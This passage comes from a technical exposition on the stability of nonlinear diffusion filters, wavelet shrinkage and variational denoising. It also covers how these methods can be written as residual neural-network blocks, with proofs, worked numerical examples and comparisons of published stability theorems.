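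For every convex regulariser, the proof of nonexpansiveness works for any $\alpha > 0$, so there is no upper limit on $\alpha$. Radmoser and colleagues connect this to implicit schemes, noting that regularisation theory could supply their well-known unconditional stability. By contrast, Sherry and colleagues point out that no explicit Runge–Kutta method preserves nonexpansiveness at every step size.

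However, each implicit step requires solving a system of equations. With the Tikhonov penalty, the system is linear and a computer can solve it in time proportional to the number of samples. The other penalties lead to nonlinear systems, which usually need an iterative solver.

### What survives without convexity

The implicit step has three further stability properties that don't depend on convexity or on $\alpha$. They only require that $\Phi(r)$ never has the opposite sign to $r$, so that brightness never flows from darker points to brighter ones.

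The proof of range stability starts from the largest output value $u_i$. Neither neighbour is higher, so brightness can only have flowed away from sample $i$, and $u_i \le f_i$. The output therefore never exceeds the largest input value. The same argument, applied to the smallest output value, shows that the output never falls below the smallest input value.

Sign stability follows in the same way. If we ignore zeros, the sign changes of $u$ divide it into alternating stretches of positive and negative samples. At the highest sample of a positive stretch, neither neighbour is higher, so $f_i \ge u_i > 0$. Similarly, $f_i$ is negative at the lowest sample of a negative stretch. Every stretch contains a sample where $f$ has the same sign as $u$, so $f$ has at least as many sign changes as $u$.

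To prove norm stability, we multiply the equation for each sample by $u_i$ and sum over $i$. The flux terms combine to $-\sum_i \Phi(u_{i+1} - u_i)(u_{i+1} - u_i)$, which is never positive. Therefore $\|u\|_2^2 \le \langle f, u\rangle \le \|f\|_2\,\|u\|_2$, which gives $\|u\|_2 \le \|f\|_2$.

The truncated quadratic penalty meets the condition on $\Phi$ despite its kink at $\kappa$, because no minimiser has a difference of exactly that size. Its minimiser is therefore range stable, norm stable and sign stable for every $\alpha$, even though an arbitrarily small input perturbation can make it jump.

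### How much nonconvexity is too much

A nonconvex regulariser does not always cause jumps, because the data term is itself convex and can compensate for some nonconvexity in $\Psi$. The Perona–Malik diffusivity belongs to the regulariser $\Psi(r) = \lambda^2\ln(1 + r^2/\lambda^2)$. Since the slope of its flux is never below $-\tfrac18$, repeating the comparison of two minimisers gives

$$\langle f - \tilde f,\, u - v\rangle \ge \Big(1 - \frac{\alpha}{2}\Big)\|u - v\|_2^2.$$

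So for $\alpha < 2$ the minimiser is unique, and its Lipschitz constant with respect to the input is at most $2/(2 - \alpha)$. At $\alpha = 1$ the bound is 2, compared with about 1.65 for the earlier bound on space-discrete diffusion up to time 1. The argument gives no such guarantee for the truncated quadratic penalty at any $\alpha$, because its flux drops abruptly at $\kappa$.

With grid size $h$ the condition becomes $\alpha < 2h^2$, so the safe range shrinks to zero as the grid gets finer. In the continuous limit the energy no longer has a minimiser. Take $\lambda = 1$ and a ramp of height 1. The ramp adds about 0.46 to the energy if its width is 0.1, but only 0.014 if its width is 0.001. A staircase with many small, nearly vertical steps can therefore follow $f$ as closely as one likes while adding almost nothing to the energy. The energy gets arbitrarily close to zero but reaches it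 only if $f$ is constant. This fits Scherzer and Weickert's conclusion that one cannot expect minimising sequences for the Perona–Malik energy to converge to a minimiser.

Even some convex penalties cause difficulties in the continuous setting. Radmoser and colleagues prove existence, uniqueness and range stability for convex regularisers that grow at least in proportion to the squared slope. The TV penalty grows too slowly for this theory, but others have proved similar results for it with different tools. On a grid, the TV penalty needs no special treatment.

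Radmoser and colleagues also describe a compromise for filters with a decreasing flux, which computes the diffusivities from the old signal and holds them fixed during an implicit step. Each step then minimises a quadratic, hence convex, energy, and range stability holds for any step length. But the energy now depends on the data, so two inputs no longer share the same $R$ and the proof of nonexpansiveness doesn't apply. For signals of two samples, with the Perona–Malik diffusivity, $\lambda = 1$ and $\alpha = 10$, such a step reduces a difference of 7 between the samples to 5.00 and a difference of 8 to 6.12, so the two differences are 1 apart before the step and 1.12 apart after it.

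### Continuity results for inverse problems

In deblurring and tomography, the data have the form $y = Kx + \text{noise}$, where $x$ is the unknown signal and the linear map $K$ describes the measurement. Hanke and Groetsch, in *Nonstationary Iterated Tikhonov Regularization*, study problems in which the inverse of $K$ is discontinuous. For example, Gaussian blur with standard deviation 1 multiplies $\sin(\omega t)$ by $e^{-\omega^2/2}$, so undoing it magnifies an error at frequency $\omega = 6$ about 66 million times, and errors at higher frequencies even more.

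Regularisation replaces the inverse with the minimiser of $\|Ku - y\|_2^2 + \alpha R(u)$. The classical theory gives three kinds of results, under suitable conditions on $K$ and $R$:

- Stability: for fixed $\alpha$, if a sequence of data converges to $y$, then some subsequence of the minimisers converges to a minimiser for $y$. If that minimiser is unique, the whole sequence converges to it.
- Convergence: if the noise level $\delta$ tends to zero, and $\alpha$ does too but slowly enough that $\delta^2/\alpha \to 0$, then the minimisers approach a solution of the noise-free problem, again possibly along subsequences.
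- Convergence rates: under extra assumptions on the true solution, one can also say how fast the error falls with $\delta$.

Bleyer and Leitão, in *On Tikhonov Functionals Penalized by Bregman Distances*, prove results of all three kinds for both linear and nonlinear problems.

None of these results implies a Lipschitz bound. The stability theorem holds even for the truncated quadratic penalty on two samples. If $D$ approaches $\sqrt2$ alternately from below and above, the output difference alternates between values near 0.71 and 1.41. Each subsequence converges to a minimiser of the limiting problem, as the theorem requires.

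Convergence rates describe how the output approaches the true signal, but the distance they use may not be Euclidean. Bleyer and Leitão state their rates in the *Bregman distance*, $R(u) - R(v) - \langle p,\, u - v\rangle$, where $p$ is a subgradient of $R$ at $v$. For $R(u) = \|u\|_2^2$ this is the squared Euclidean distance. But if $R$ is the total variation of a two-sample signal, the Bregman distance between $(0, 1)$ and $(0, 5)$ is zero, so a small value need not mean that two signals are close.

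The proof for denoising does partly carry over to inverse problems. For convex $R$ and two data sets $y$ and $\tilde y$ with minimisers $u$ and $v$, the same steps give

$$\|Ku - Kv\|_2 \le \|y - \tilde y\|_2.$$

The predicted measurements are therefore a nonexpansive function of the data, but the reconstructed signals may not be. If $K$ shrinks some signals by a factor of 100 and none by more, the bound on $\|u - v\|_2$ is 100 times the bound on the difference between the predicted measurements. If $K$ maps some nonzero signals to zero, the inequality alone gives no bound on $\|u - v\|_2$.

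Penalising the size of the signal itself, with $R(u) = \|u\|_2^2$, gives a Lipschitz bound of $1/(2\sqrt\alpha)$ for every $K$. This is 5 for $\alpha = 0.01$ and 50 for $\alpha = 0.0001$. The convergence theorem requires $\alpha$ to tend to zero as the data improve, so the bound grows without limit as the reconstruction becomes more accurate.

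## Writing the three methods as one residual block

An explicit diffusion step takes the differences between neighbouring samples, applies the flux function to each, takes differences again and adds the result to the old signal. In 2020 Alt and colleagues showed that this is a special case of a residual block. A single-level wavelet shrinkage step is the same operation, and a chain of such blocks can approximate variational regularisation. All three families therefore lead to the same block and differ only in its activation function.

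In this construction, the filters are fixed and the denoising method determines the activation function, whereas in a convolutional network training normally determines the filters and the activation function is a simple one such as ReLU.

### The diffusion block

Let $D^+$ be the matrix that computes forward differences, $(D^+u)_i = (u_{i+1} - u_i)/h$, and $D^-$ the one that computes backward differences, $(D^-v)_i = (v_i - v_{i-1})/h$. Differences that would reach beyond the ends of the signal count as zero. The explicit scheme then becomes

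$$u^{k+1} = u^k + \tau D^-\,\Phi\big(D^+ u^k\big).$$

The general residual block was $u = \sigma_2\big(f + W_2\,\sigma_1(W_1 f + b_1) + b_2\big)$. Proposition 1 of Alt and colleagues states that the two are equivalent if

$$W_1 = D^+, \quad \sigma_1 = \Phi, \quad W_2 = \tau D^-, \quad \sigma_2 = \mathrm{Id}, \quad b_1 = b_2 = 0,$$

where $\mathrm{Id}$ is the identity, so there is no outer activation. They call this special case a *diffusion block*.

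In this example, $h = 1$, $\tau = \tfrac14$, and the activation function clips its argument to $[-2, 2]$. The input has a small ripple followed by an edge of height 10.

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Input | $(0,\ 1,\ 0,\ 10,\ 10)$ |
| Forward differences | $(1,\ -1,\ 10,\ 0)$ |
| Clipping | $(1,\ -1,\ 2,\ 0)$ |
| Backward differences, times $\tfrac14$ | $(0.25,\ -0.5,\ 0.75,\ -0.5,\ 0)$ |
| Sum with the input | $(0.25,\ 0.5,\ 0.75,\ 9.5,\ 10)$ |

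The ripple has become a gentle slope, and the edge is still 8.75 high. Without the clipping, the edge would have dropped to 4.75.

The last stage of a diffusion block is the skip connection, which comes from the time discretisation. The explicit scheme replaces the rate of change $\partial_t u$ in the diffusion equation with $(u^{k+1} - u^k)/\tau$. Solving for the new signal $u^{k+1}$ moves $u^k$ to the right-hand side, where the block adds it to the correction. Without the skip connection, the block would return only the change over one time step, which is the fourth row of the table.

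Depth then corresponds to diffusion time, with a chain of $m$ blocks approximating diffusion up to time $T = m\tau$. With $\tau = \tfrac14$, it takes 40 blocks to reach time 10. Each skip connection starts from the previous block's output, not from the original signal. Alt and colleagues contrast this with an earlier trainable diffusion model by Chen and colleagues, in which every step also includes a term that pulls the result back towards the original image. Because of that term, the earlier model does not translate directly into a chain of residual blocks.

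The general bound for residual networks, $(1+\varepsilon)^K$, ignores the direction of each correction. In a diffusion block the two filters determine this direction, because $D^-$ is the negative transpose of $D^+$. For $h = 1$ and the penalty $R(u) = \sum_i \Psi(u_{i+1} - u_i)$, the block computes

$$u^{k+1} = u^k - \frac{\tau}{2}\,\nabla R(u^k),$$

which is a step of gradient descent on the roughness of the signal. With the opposite sign in the outer filter, the same block would make the signal rougher. (Alt-Veit moves the factor $\tau$ from the outer filter into the activation function, so that the outer filter is exactly the negative transpose of the inner one. The output is the same.)

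### Converting between the four functions

A step of shift-invariant Haar wavelet shrinkage on a single level is an explicit diffusion step, so it is already a diffusion block.

Variational regularisation translates only approximately, because $m$ explicit steps of length $\tau = \alpha/m$ replace a single implicit step. For $\alpha = 10$, $h = 1$ and a diffusivity of at most 1, range stability requires at least 20 blocks and sign stability requires at least 40. Adding more blocks brings the output closer to the result of continuous-time diffusion, not to the minimiser.

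Each method has one characteristic function, and Alt and colleagues give formulas for converting any of these functions into any other. It is enough to know how each relates to the activation function $\Phi$. For $h = 1$ and $\tau = \alpha = \tfrac14$, the relations are:

| Function | How to get $\Phi$ from it | How to get it from $\Phi$ |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusivity $g$ | $\Phi(r) = g(r)\,r$ | $g(r) = \Phi(r)/r$ |
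| Regulariser $\Psi$ | $\Phi(r) = \tfrac12\Psi'(r)$ | $\Psi(r) = 2\int_0^r \Phi(x)\,dx$ |
| Shrinkage function $S$ | $\Phi(r) = r - \sqrt2\,S\big(r/\sqrt2\big)$ | $S(r) = r - \Phi\big(\sqrt2\,r\big)/\sqrt2$ |

For instance, differentiating a regulariser $\Psi$ gives $\Phi$, and the last row then gives the shrinkage function $S(r) = r - \Psi'(\sqrt2\,r)/(2\sqrt2)$.

Only the last row depends on the step size, because a shrinkage function describes the effect of a whole step, and a longer step removes more. The diffusivity and the regulariser describe the process regardless of its duration. The general formula for the last row is $S(r) = r - 2\sqrt2\,\tau\,\Phi(\sqrt2\,r)$, where the factors of $\sqrt2$ appear because a Haar coefficient is the difference between two samples divided by $\sqrt2$. The value $\tau = \tfrac14$ is the largest step that guarantees sign stability when the diffusivity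 reaches 1, as it does in all the examples below.

In the last row, wavelet shrinkage reduces a coefficient $r$ by $\Phi(\sqrt2\,r)/\sqrt2$, so a graph of the activation function $\Phi$ shows, up to scaling, how much the filter removes from coefficients of each size.

### Soft shrinkage as an activation function

Let $\theta$ be the threshold of soft shrinkage and $\kappa = \sqrt2\,\theta$. The conversion formula then gives three cases.

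1. If $|r| \le \kappa$, then $|r/\sqrt2| \le \theta$, so $S(r/\sqrt2) = 0$ and $\Phi(r) = r$.
2. If $r > \kappa$, then $\Phi(r) = r - \sqrt2\,\big(r/\sqrt2 - \theta\big) = \kappa$.
3. If $r < -\kappa$, the same calculation gives $\Phi(r) = -\kappa$.

The activation function clips its argument to $[-\kappa, \kappa]$, as in the example above, where $\theta = \sqrt2$. Dividing the activation function by $r$ gives the capped TV diffusivity, and integrating it gives the Huber penalty.

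Clipping may look unusual for a neural network, but Alt and colleagues show that a linear term and two ReLU units are enough to express it:

$$\Phi(r) = r - \mathrm{ReLU}(r - \kappa) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-r - \kappa).$$

One ReLU unit removes the part of $r$ above $\kappa$, and the other removes the part below $-\kappa$. The linear term $r$ alone would give linear diffusion, which for $\tau = \tfrac14$ averages each sample with its neighbours with weights $\tfrac14, \tfrac12, \tfrac14$. In effect, the block blurs the whole signal, and the two ReLU units undo part of the blurring at steep edges.

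One can also drop the linear term, because $\Phi(r) = \mathrm{ReLU}(r + \kappa) - \mathrm{ReLU}(r - \kappa) - \kappa$. The constant $-\kappa$ cancels when the outer filter takes differences, except at the two end samples, where an outer bias can correct for it. A standard residual block with two hidden channels, ReLU activations inside and no outer activation can therefore compute a soft shrinkage step exactly. Ordinary residual networks can already represent stable blocks of this kind, though nothing in ordinary training leads to them.

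### Perona–Malik diffusion as an activation function

For the second worked case, Alt and colleagues use the exponential diffusivity of Perona and Malik. The conversion formulas give

$$g(r) = e^{-r^2/(2\lambda^2)}, \qquad \Phi(r) = r\,e^{-r^2/(2\lambda^2)},$$

$$\Psi(r) = 2\lambda^2\big(1 - e^{-r^2/(2\lambda^2)}\big), \qquad S(r) = r\,\big(1 - e^{-r^2/\lambda^2}\big).$$

The activation function peaks at $\lambda/\sqrt e \approx 0.61\,\lambda$ when $r = \lambda$, then falls towards zero. At $r = 3\lambda$ it is about $0.03\,\lambda$.

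The regulariser levels off at $2\lambda^2$, so it resembles a smooth version of the truncated quadratic penalty and penalises all large edges almost equally. The shrinkage function has no threshold. It keeps 1% of a coefficient of size $\lambda/10$, 63% of one of size $\lambda$ and 98% of one of size $2\lambda$.

With $\lambda = 2$, one block turns the earlier signal $(0, 1, 0, 10, 10)$ into approximately $(0.22, 0.56, 0.22, 10, 10)$. The ripple's height falls from 1 to 0.34. The edge's height falls by only 0.22, almost entirely because the block smooths the ripple beside it.

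Finitely many ReLU units cannot represent this curve exactly, because they produce only straight pieces. Extra layers can approximate it, but Alt and colleagues suggest that using the function itself may allow networks with fewer layers.

### Monotone and nonmonotone activation functions

Alt and colleagues work out six cases in all. The table gives the formulas for $r \ge 0$, with $\kappa = \sqrt2\,\theta$.

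| Method | Activation $\Phi(r)$ | Shrinkage $S(r)$ | Monotone activation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant diffusivity | $r$ | $0$ | yes |
| Charbonnier | $r/\sqrt{1 + r^2/\lambda^2}$ | $r - r/\sqrt{1 + 2r^2/\lambda^2}$ | yes |
| Soft shrinkage | $r$ up to $\kappa$, then $\kappa$ | $0$ up to $\theta$, then $r - \theta$ | yes |
| Perona–Malik (exponential) | $r\,e^{-r^2/(2\lambda^2)}$ | $r - r\,e^{-r^2/\lambda^2}$ | no |
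| Garrote shrinkage | $r$ up to $\kappa$, then $\kappa^2/r$ | $0$ up to $\theta$, then $r - \theta^2/r$ | no |
| Hard shrinkage | $r$ up to $\kappa$, then $0$ | $0$ up to $\theta$, then $r$ | no |

The three monotone cases are the ones with convex regularisers. (Alt and colleagues call all three strictly convex, but the Huber penalty is not, because parts of it are straight.)

Shrinkage reduces a coefficient $r$ by $\Phi(\sqrt2\,r)/\sqrt2$. A monotone activation therefore reduces large coefficients at least as much as small ones, so real edges lose contrast. For large coefficients, Charbonnier shrinkage behaves much like soft shrinkage with threshold $\lambda/\sqrt2$. In the three nonmonotone cases, very large coefficients stay almost unchanged.

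In the denoising test by Mrázek and colleagues, the nonmonotone functions usually did better. For an input with a signal-to-noise ratio of 8, the best average ratios after denoising were 8.7 for linear shrinkage, 14.8 for Charbonnier, 16.2 for soft, 16.8 for Perona–Malik (with the rational rather than the exponential diffusivity), 19.3 for garrote and 20.2 for hard shrinkage. With the noisiest input, soft shrinkage did slightly better than Perona–Malik, 10.1 to 9.9. The test applied shrinkage on several levels to a single piecewise constant signal, and such a signal favours methods that preserve jumps. The test compares the shrinkage functions but provides little evidence about how a network built from diffusion blocks would perform.

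Nonmonotone activation functions are rare in convolutional networks. Alt and colleagues found two proposals to use them, from 1993 and 1994, on the grounds that they increase a network's storage capacity or have certain optimality properties, but these had no influence on modern designs. A more recent exception is Swish, a smoothed ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative arguments. Alt-Veit notes that it has improved image classification. But Swish is nonmonotone only near zero, while the functions in the table decrease for large arguments, which correspond to steep edges in a diffusion block.

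### Antisymmetry

All six activation functions are antisymmetric, $\Phi(-r) = -\Phi(r)$, because the diffusivity depends only on the size of a slope, not its direction. Negating a signal before filtering therefore gives the same result as negating it after. This is a natural requirement for a denoiser, which should treat a dark line on a bright background the same way as a bright line on a dark one.

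ReLU doesn't meet this requirement. If we used it as $\Phi$ in a diffusion block, the diffusivity would be 1 for rising slopes and 0 for falling ones. With $\tau = \tfrac14$, the block would turn $(0, 10)$ into $(2.5, 7.5)$ but leave $(10, 0)$ unchanged. The output would still stay within the input's range, so antisymmetry matters more for good filtering than for stability.

### Stability at any depth

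Proposition 2 of Alt and colleagues concerns a chain of any number of diffusion blocks whose activation function $\Phi$ is antisymmetric and has a finite Lipschitz constant $L$. The chain is range stable if

$$\tau \le \frac{h^2}{2L},$$

and it is also sign stable if $\tau$ is at most half as large, $\tau \le h^2/(4L)$.

For a single block, this follows from the proofs for explicit diffusion and wavelet shrinkage. For many blocks, it follows by induction. If all values after $k$ blocks lie within the range of the original signal $f$, the next block keeps its output within the range of its input $u^k$, and therefore within the range of $f$. The number of sign changes also cannot increase from one block to the next, so it never exceeds the number in $f$.

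The induction is short because the guarantee for one block holds for every input, including the outputs of earlier blocks. The guarantee doesn't weaken with depth, whereas the bound $(1+\varepsilon)^K$ grows with every block. The two are not directly comparable, however, since $(1+\varepsilon)^K$ limits the distance between two outputs and Proposition 2 only compares an output with its own input. The induction doesn't require identical blocks, so each block can have its own contrast parameter and step size, as long as it stays within its own limit.

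The statement assumes that $\Phi(r) = g(r)\,r$ with a nonnegative diffusivity $g$. Antisymmetry and a finite $L$ are not enough. The function $\Phi(r) = -r$ has both properties, but with $\tau = \tfrac14$ it turns the spike $(0, 10, 0)$ into $(-2.5, 15, -2.5)$.

Second, Alt and colleagues derive the limit by equating $L$ with the largest diffusivity $g_{\max}$, but in general one only knows that $g_{\max} \le L$. (In their follow-up paper of 2021, Alt and colleagues use only the inequality.) The two are equal for the five continuous activation functions in the table, where both are 1. They differ if $\Phi$ falls more steeply than it ever rises. One example is a diffusivity of Weickert's that Mrázek and colleagues also tested,

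$$g(r) = 1 - \exp\!\Big(-3.31488\,\frac{\lambda^8}{r^8}\Big),$$

with $g(0) = 1$. Its largest value is 1, but the slope of its flux function reaches about $-2.33$, so $L \approx 2.33$. For $h = 1$, Proposition 2 then allows steps only up to 0.21, although the original proof for diffusion guarantees range stability up to 0.5. The proposition remains correct, but it is stricter than necessary.

Hard shrinkage is the extreme case because its activation function drops from $\kappa$ to zero at $r = \kappa$ and so has no finite Lipschitz constant. Proposition 2 therefore gives no guarantee for any step size. The diffusivity is still at most 1, which is all the earlier proofs require, so for $h = 1$ a chain of hard-shrinkage blocks is range stable for $\tau \le \tfrac12$ and sign stable for $\tau \le \tfrac14$. However, the chain is not well-posed, because its output can jump when the input crosses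 the threshold.

Alt and colleagues conclude that a network can use nonmonotone activations and still be well-posed and stable in the strictest sense. This is true for range and sign stability, and for well-posedness if the activation is continuous. But they do not consider nonexpansiveness, even though soft shrinkage and convex regularisation both have it.

### What the construction leaves out

The 2020 paper contains no experiments, so it provides no evidence on how well such networks denoise or classify. Alt and colleagues keep the setting simple, mainly for teaching purposes. They use one-dimensional signals, a single channel, fixed filters and one scale, and leave out other common parts of convolutional networks, such as pooling. Alt-Veit later describes the paper as an unpublished technical report and its framework as mainly of tutorial value.

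With fixed filters, there is little left to train except the contrast parameter, the step size and perhaps the shape of the activation function. A chain of diffusion blocks is then a classical diffusion filter written in neural network notation. Standard deep-learning software can run it on graphics processors, and one can refine it gradually by learning parts of it. But this also means that Proposition 2 does not yet cover the networks that people usually train.

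The link to wavelets is limited because the network uses a single scale. It repeats shrinkage on the finest level, whereas practical wavelet shrinkage uses several levels at once. Repetition spreads information across the signal, but the resulting filter differs from that of multilevel shrinkage.

Fixing the filters is the most serious restriction, because range stability depends on them. A difference filter gives zero on a constant signal, so a diffusion block leaves such a signal unchanged. Suppose we replace the inner filter with the identity and the outer one with $-\tau$ times the identity, which preserves the relation between the two. With $\Phi(r) = r$ and $\tau = \tfrac14$, the block turns the constant signal $(5, 5)$ into $(3.75, 3.75)$, which is outside the original range. The norm does decrease, however, and Alt and colleagues proved norm stability for general filters in 2021.

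## Bounded output versus small change in output

Norm stability limits how large an output can be, but not how far it moves when the input changes slightly. Theorems of both kinds exist for the same residual block,

$$u^{k+1} = u^k - \tau K^\top\,\Phi\big(K u^k\big).$$

This is a diffusion block in which any matrix $K$, such as a convolution with learned filters, can replace the difference filter. The outer filter is still the negative transpose of the inner one. A chain of such blocks is called a *symmetric residual network*.

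The theorem on norm stability allows nonmonotone activation functions, while the theorems that compare two inputs require monotone ones. No proof could remove this requirement, because a chain of blocks can meet every condition for norm stability and still magnify a small input perturbation by a factor of 18, as a two-pixel example will show.

### Three theorems

Alt, Schrader and colleagues (2021), in *Connections between Numerical Algorithms for PDEs and Neural Networks*, prove that a symmetric residual network of any depth is norm stable and well-posed if

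$$\tau \le \frac{2}{L\,\|K\|_2^2},$$

where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of $\Phi$. This is their Theorem 2. For the difference filter, $\|K\|_2^2$ is just below $4/h^2$, so the limit is practically the same as the limit $h^2/(2L)$ for range stability.

Their proof uses $\Phi(r) = g(r)\,r$ to write the block as a matrix times its input. Let $G(u)$ be the diagonal matrix with the diffusivities $g\big((Ku)_i\big)$ on its diagonal. Then

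$$u^{k+1} = \big(I - \tau K^\top G(u^k)\,K\big)\,u^k.$$

All entries of $G$ lie between 0 and $L$, so the eigenvalues of $K^\top G K$ lie between 0 and $L\|K\|_2^2$. Under the step limit, the eigenvalues of the whole matrix lie between $-1$ and 1. A symmetric matrix with such eigenvalues cannot lengthen a vector, so the norm does not grow. The proof requires $g$ to be nonnegative, but $\Phi$ need not be monotone. The proof also covers ReLU, because ReLU multiplies each number by 0 or 1.

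Ruthotto and Haber (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks Motivated by Partial Differential Equations*, had studied the same kind of network in continuous time,

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = -K(t)^\top \sigma\big(K(t)\,Y\big).$$

They call it stable if the distance between two solutions $Y$ and $\tilde Y$ never exceeds $M$ times their initial distance, for a constant $M$ that doesn't depend on the running time. Their Theorem 1 guarantees this for every monotone activation function $\sigma$. Leaving normalisation layers aside, the key line is

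$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\frac12\|Y - \tilde Y\|_2^2 = -\big\langle \sigma(KY) - \sigma(K\tilde Y),\; KY - K\tilde Y\big\rangle \le 0.$$

This repeats the earlier calculation for continuous diffusion with a rising flux, with $K$ replacing the spatial derivative. The distance never grows, so $M = 1$ is enough.

A real network takes finite steps. Ruthotto and Haber argue that a small enough step keeps the discrete network stable, but they give no formula for its size. In their experiments they set the step to 1 and restricted the filter weights to between $-1$ and 1, which does not by itself ensure stability. On a large single-channel image, a 3-by-3 filter with all weights equal to 1 has a spectral norm close to 9, so with ReLU the safe step is only about $2/81 \approx 0.025$.

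Sherry and colleagues prove that the discrete block is nonexpansive if the activation is monotone and $\tau$ satisfies the same limit as in Theorem 2, $\tau L\|K\|_2^2 \le 2$. (Their algorithm box prints a stricter limit of 1.) They derive this from a general theorem on Runge–Kutta methods, which also covers more elaborate ways of taking a step. Meunier, Delattre and colleagues had already proved the result for the simple block in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021).

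Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry (2025), in *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems*, give a short proof. If $\Phi$ is monotone, then $K^\top\Phi(Ku)$ is the gradient of a convex function $V$, and this gradient has a Lipschitz constant of at most $\beta = L\|K\|_2^2$. The Baillon–Haddad theorem from convex analysis then gives

$$\big\langle \nabla V(u) - \nabla V(v),\; u - v\big\rangle \ge \frac1\beta\,\|\nabla V(u) - \nabla V(v)\|_2^2.$$

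Expanding the square of the distance after one block and inserting this inequality leads to

$$\|u^{k+1} - v^{k+1}\|_2^2 \le \|u^k - v^k\|_2^2 + \Big(\tau^2 - \frac{2\tau}{\beta}\Big)\,\|\nabla V(u^k) - \nabla V(v^k)\|_2^2.$$

The bracket is zero or negative exactly when $\tau \le 2/\beta$. This limit cannot be relaxed in general, because for $V(u) = \tfrac12\|u\|_2^2$ the block multiplies every distance by $|1 - \tau|$, which exceeds 1 when $\tau > 2$.

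| Theorem | Network | Activation function | Step limit | What cannot grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alt and colleagues, 2021 | discrete | may fall, if $\Phi(r)/r \ge 0$ | $2/(L\lVert K\rVert_2^2)$ | the norm of one signal |
| Ruthotto and Haber | continuous | monotone | none | the distance between two signals |
| Sherry and colleagues | discrete | monotone | $2/(L\lVert K\rVert_2^2)$ | the distance between two signals |

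The theorem for continuous time does not by itself imply the one for discrete blocks. *Non-Euclidean Monotone Operator Theory with Applications to Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022) gives a counterexample for more general networks, the map $F(x_1, x_2) = (x_2, -x_1)$. In continuous time, following $-F$ rotates the plane and preserves all distances. But a step $x - \alpha F(x)$ multiplies every distance by $\sqrt{1 + \alpha^2}$, which is greater than 1 for every $\alpha > 0$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a hundred steps increase distances by a factor of about 1.64. The symmetric block avoids this problem because its correction is the gradient of a function, and a gradient cannot produce a pure rotation. For networks that do contain rotations, Meunier and colleagues propose a different time discretisation, the midpoint rule, which preserves distances exactly.

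### Why norm stability does not carry over to two inputs

After proving that the eigenvalues lie between $-1$ and 1, Alt and colleagues write that the step is a "contraction mapping". In standard usage, this means that the map brings any two inputs closer together by at least some fixed factor. The eigenvalues do show that multiplying two signals by the *same* matrix cannot move them apart. But the matrix depends on the signal, so two inputs $u$ and $v$ generally get different matrices. The difference between their outputs is

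$$\big(I - \tau K^\top G(u)K\big)(u - v) \;-\; \tau K^\top\big(G(u) - G(v)\big)K v.$$

The eigenvalue argument covers only the first term. The second term is zero for linear diffusion, where $g$ is constant. It can matter most at edges, where the entries of $Kv$ are large and a small change in slope may noticeably change the diffusivity.

We can repair the argument by using a different matrix. For each $i$, let

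$$q_i = \frac{\Phi\big((Ku)_i\big) - \Phi\big((Kv)_i\big)}{(Ku)_i - (Kv)_i},$$

with $q_i = 0$ if the denominator is zero, and let $Q$ be the diagonal matrix with these entries. Then the difference between the outputs is exactly

$$\big(I - \tau K^\top Q K\big)(u - v).$$

The rest of the proof is the same as before, provided that every $q_i$ lies between 0 and $L$.

On the graph of $\Phi$, the diffusivity $g(r) = \Phi(r)/r$ is the slope of the line from the origin to a point, and $q_i$ is the slope of the line between two arbitrary points. $\Phi$ is monotone if no line between two points has a negative slope. The exponential Perona–Malik flux, $\Phi(r) = r\,e^{-r^2/(2\lambda^2)}$, is positive for every $r > 0$, so every line from the origin has a positive slope. But the flux decreases beyond $r = \lambda$, where a line between two points can have a slope as low as $-0.446$, so it is not monotone.

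The matrix $Q$ also shows what remains without monotonicity. If no slope is below $-m$, one block can stretch the distance between two signals by a factor of at most

$$1 + \tau m\,\|K\|_2^2,$$

as long as $\tau$ satisfies the limit from Theorem 2. This is a finite Lipschitz bound, but it grows exponentially with depth, like the general bound $(1+\varepsilon)^K$ for residual networks.

Biases preserve nonexpansiveness but can break norm stability. If the block computes $\Phi(Ku + b)$, the bias shifts both inputs to $\Phi$ by the same constant, so the slope between the two points on the graph still lies between 0 and $L$. Sherry and colleagues include biases in their theorem. Norm stability can fail because a bias can turn the zero signal into a nonzero one. For example, a block with $K = 1$, $\tau = \tfrac12$, $b = 1$ and ReLU turns 0 into $-0.5$. So neither theorem implies the other in general.

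### Monotone diffusion blocks are nonexpansive in both norms

For the difference filter, the same matrix gives a guarantee for individual samples. Let $w = u - v$ be the perturbation before the block and $w'$ the perturbation after it, and let $a_i = \tau q_i/h^2$. At every interior sample,

$$w_i' = a_{i-1}\,w_{i-1} + (1 - a_{i-1} - a_i)\,w_i + a_i\,w_{i+1}.$$

This is the formula from the proof of range stability, with the perturbation in place of the signal and $q_i$ in place of the diffusivity. If $\Phi$ is monotone and $\tau \le h^2/(2L)$, each $a_i$ lies between 0 and $\tfrac12$, and the rest of that proof applies unchanged. Therefore, no entry of $w'$ exceeds the largest entry of $w$ in absolute value.

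The block is therefore nonexpansive in the maximum norm. If a perturbation changes each input sample by at most 0.01, each output sample changes by at most 0.01, regardless of the number of blocks. The same step limit is slightly stricter than $2/(L\|K\|_2^2)$, so the block is also nonexpansive in the Euclidean norm. Charbonnier diffusion and single-level, shift-invariant soft shrinkage both meet these conditions.

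The result for the maximum norm depends on the difference filter. For example, with two samples, $K = (1\;\;2)$, the linear activation $\Phi(r) = r$ and $\tau = 0.4$, the largest step that the Euclidean theorem allows, the block turns the perturbation $(1, -1)$ into $(1.4, -0.2)$. Both have Euclidean norm $\sqrt2$, but the maximum norm grows from 1 to 1.4.

### Two pixels with a Perona–Malik flux

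The following calculation does not come from any of the cited papers. It uses two pixels whose values differ by $d > 0$, with grid size 1, the exponential Perona–Malik flux and $\tau = \tfrac14$. The matrix $K$ has a single row, $(-1\;\;1)$, so $\|K\|_2^2 = 2$. Since $L = 1$, Theorem 2 allows steps up to 1, and $\tau = \tfrac14$ also satisfies the stricter limit for sign stability.

Each pixel moves towards the other by $\tau\Phi(d)$, so the difference after one block is

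$$d_{\text{new}} = d - 2\tau\,\Phi(d) = d\,\Big(1 - \tfrac12\,e^{-d^2/(2\lambda^2)}\Big).$$

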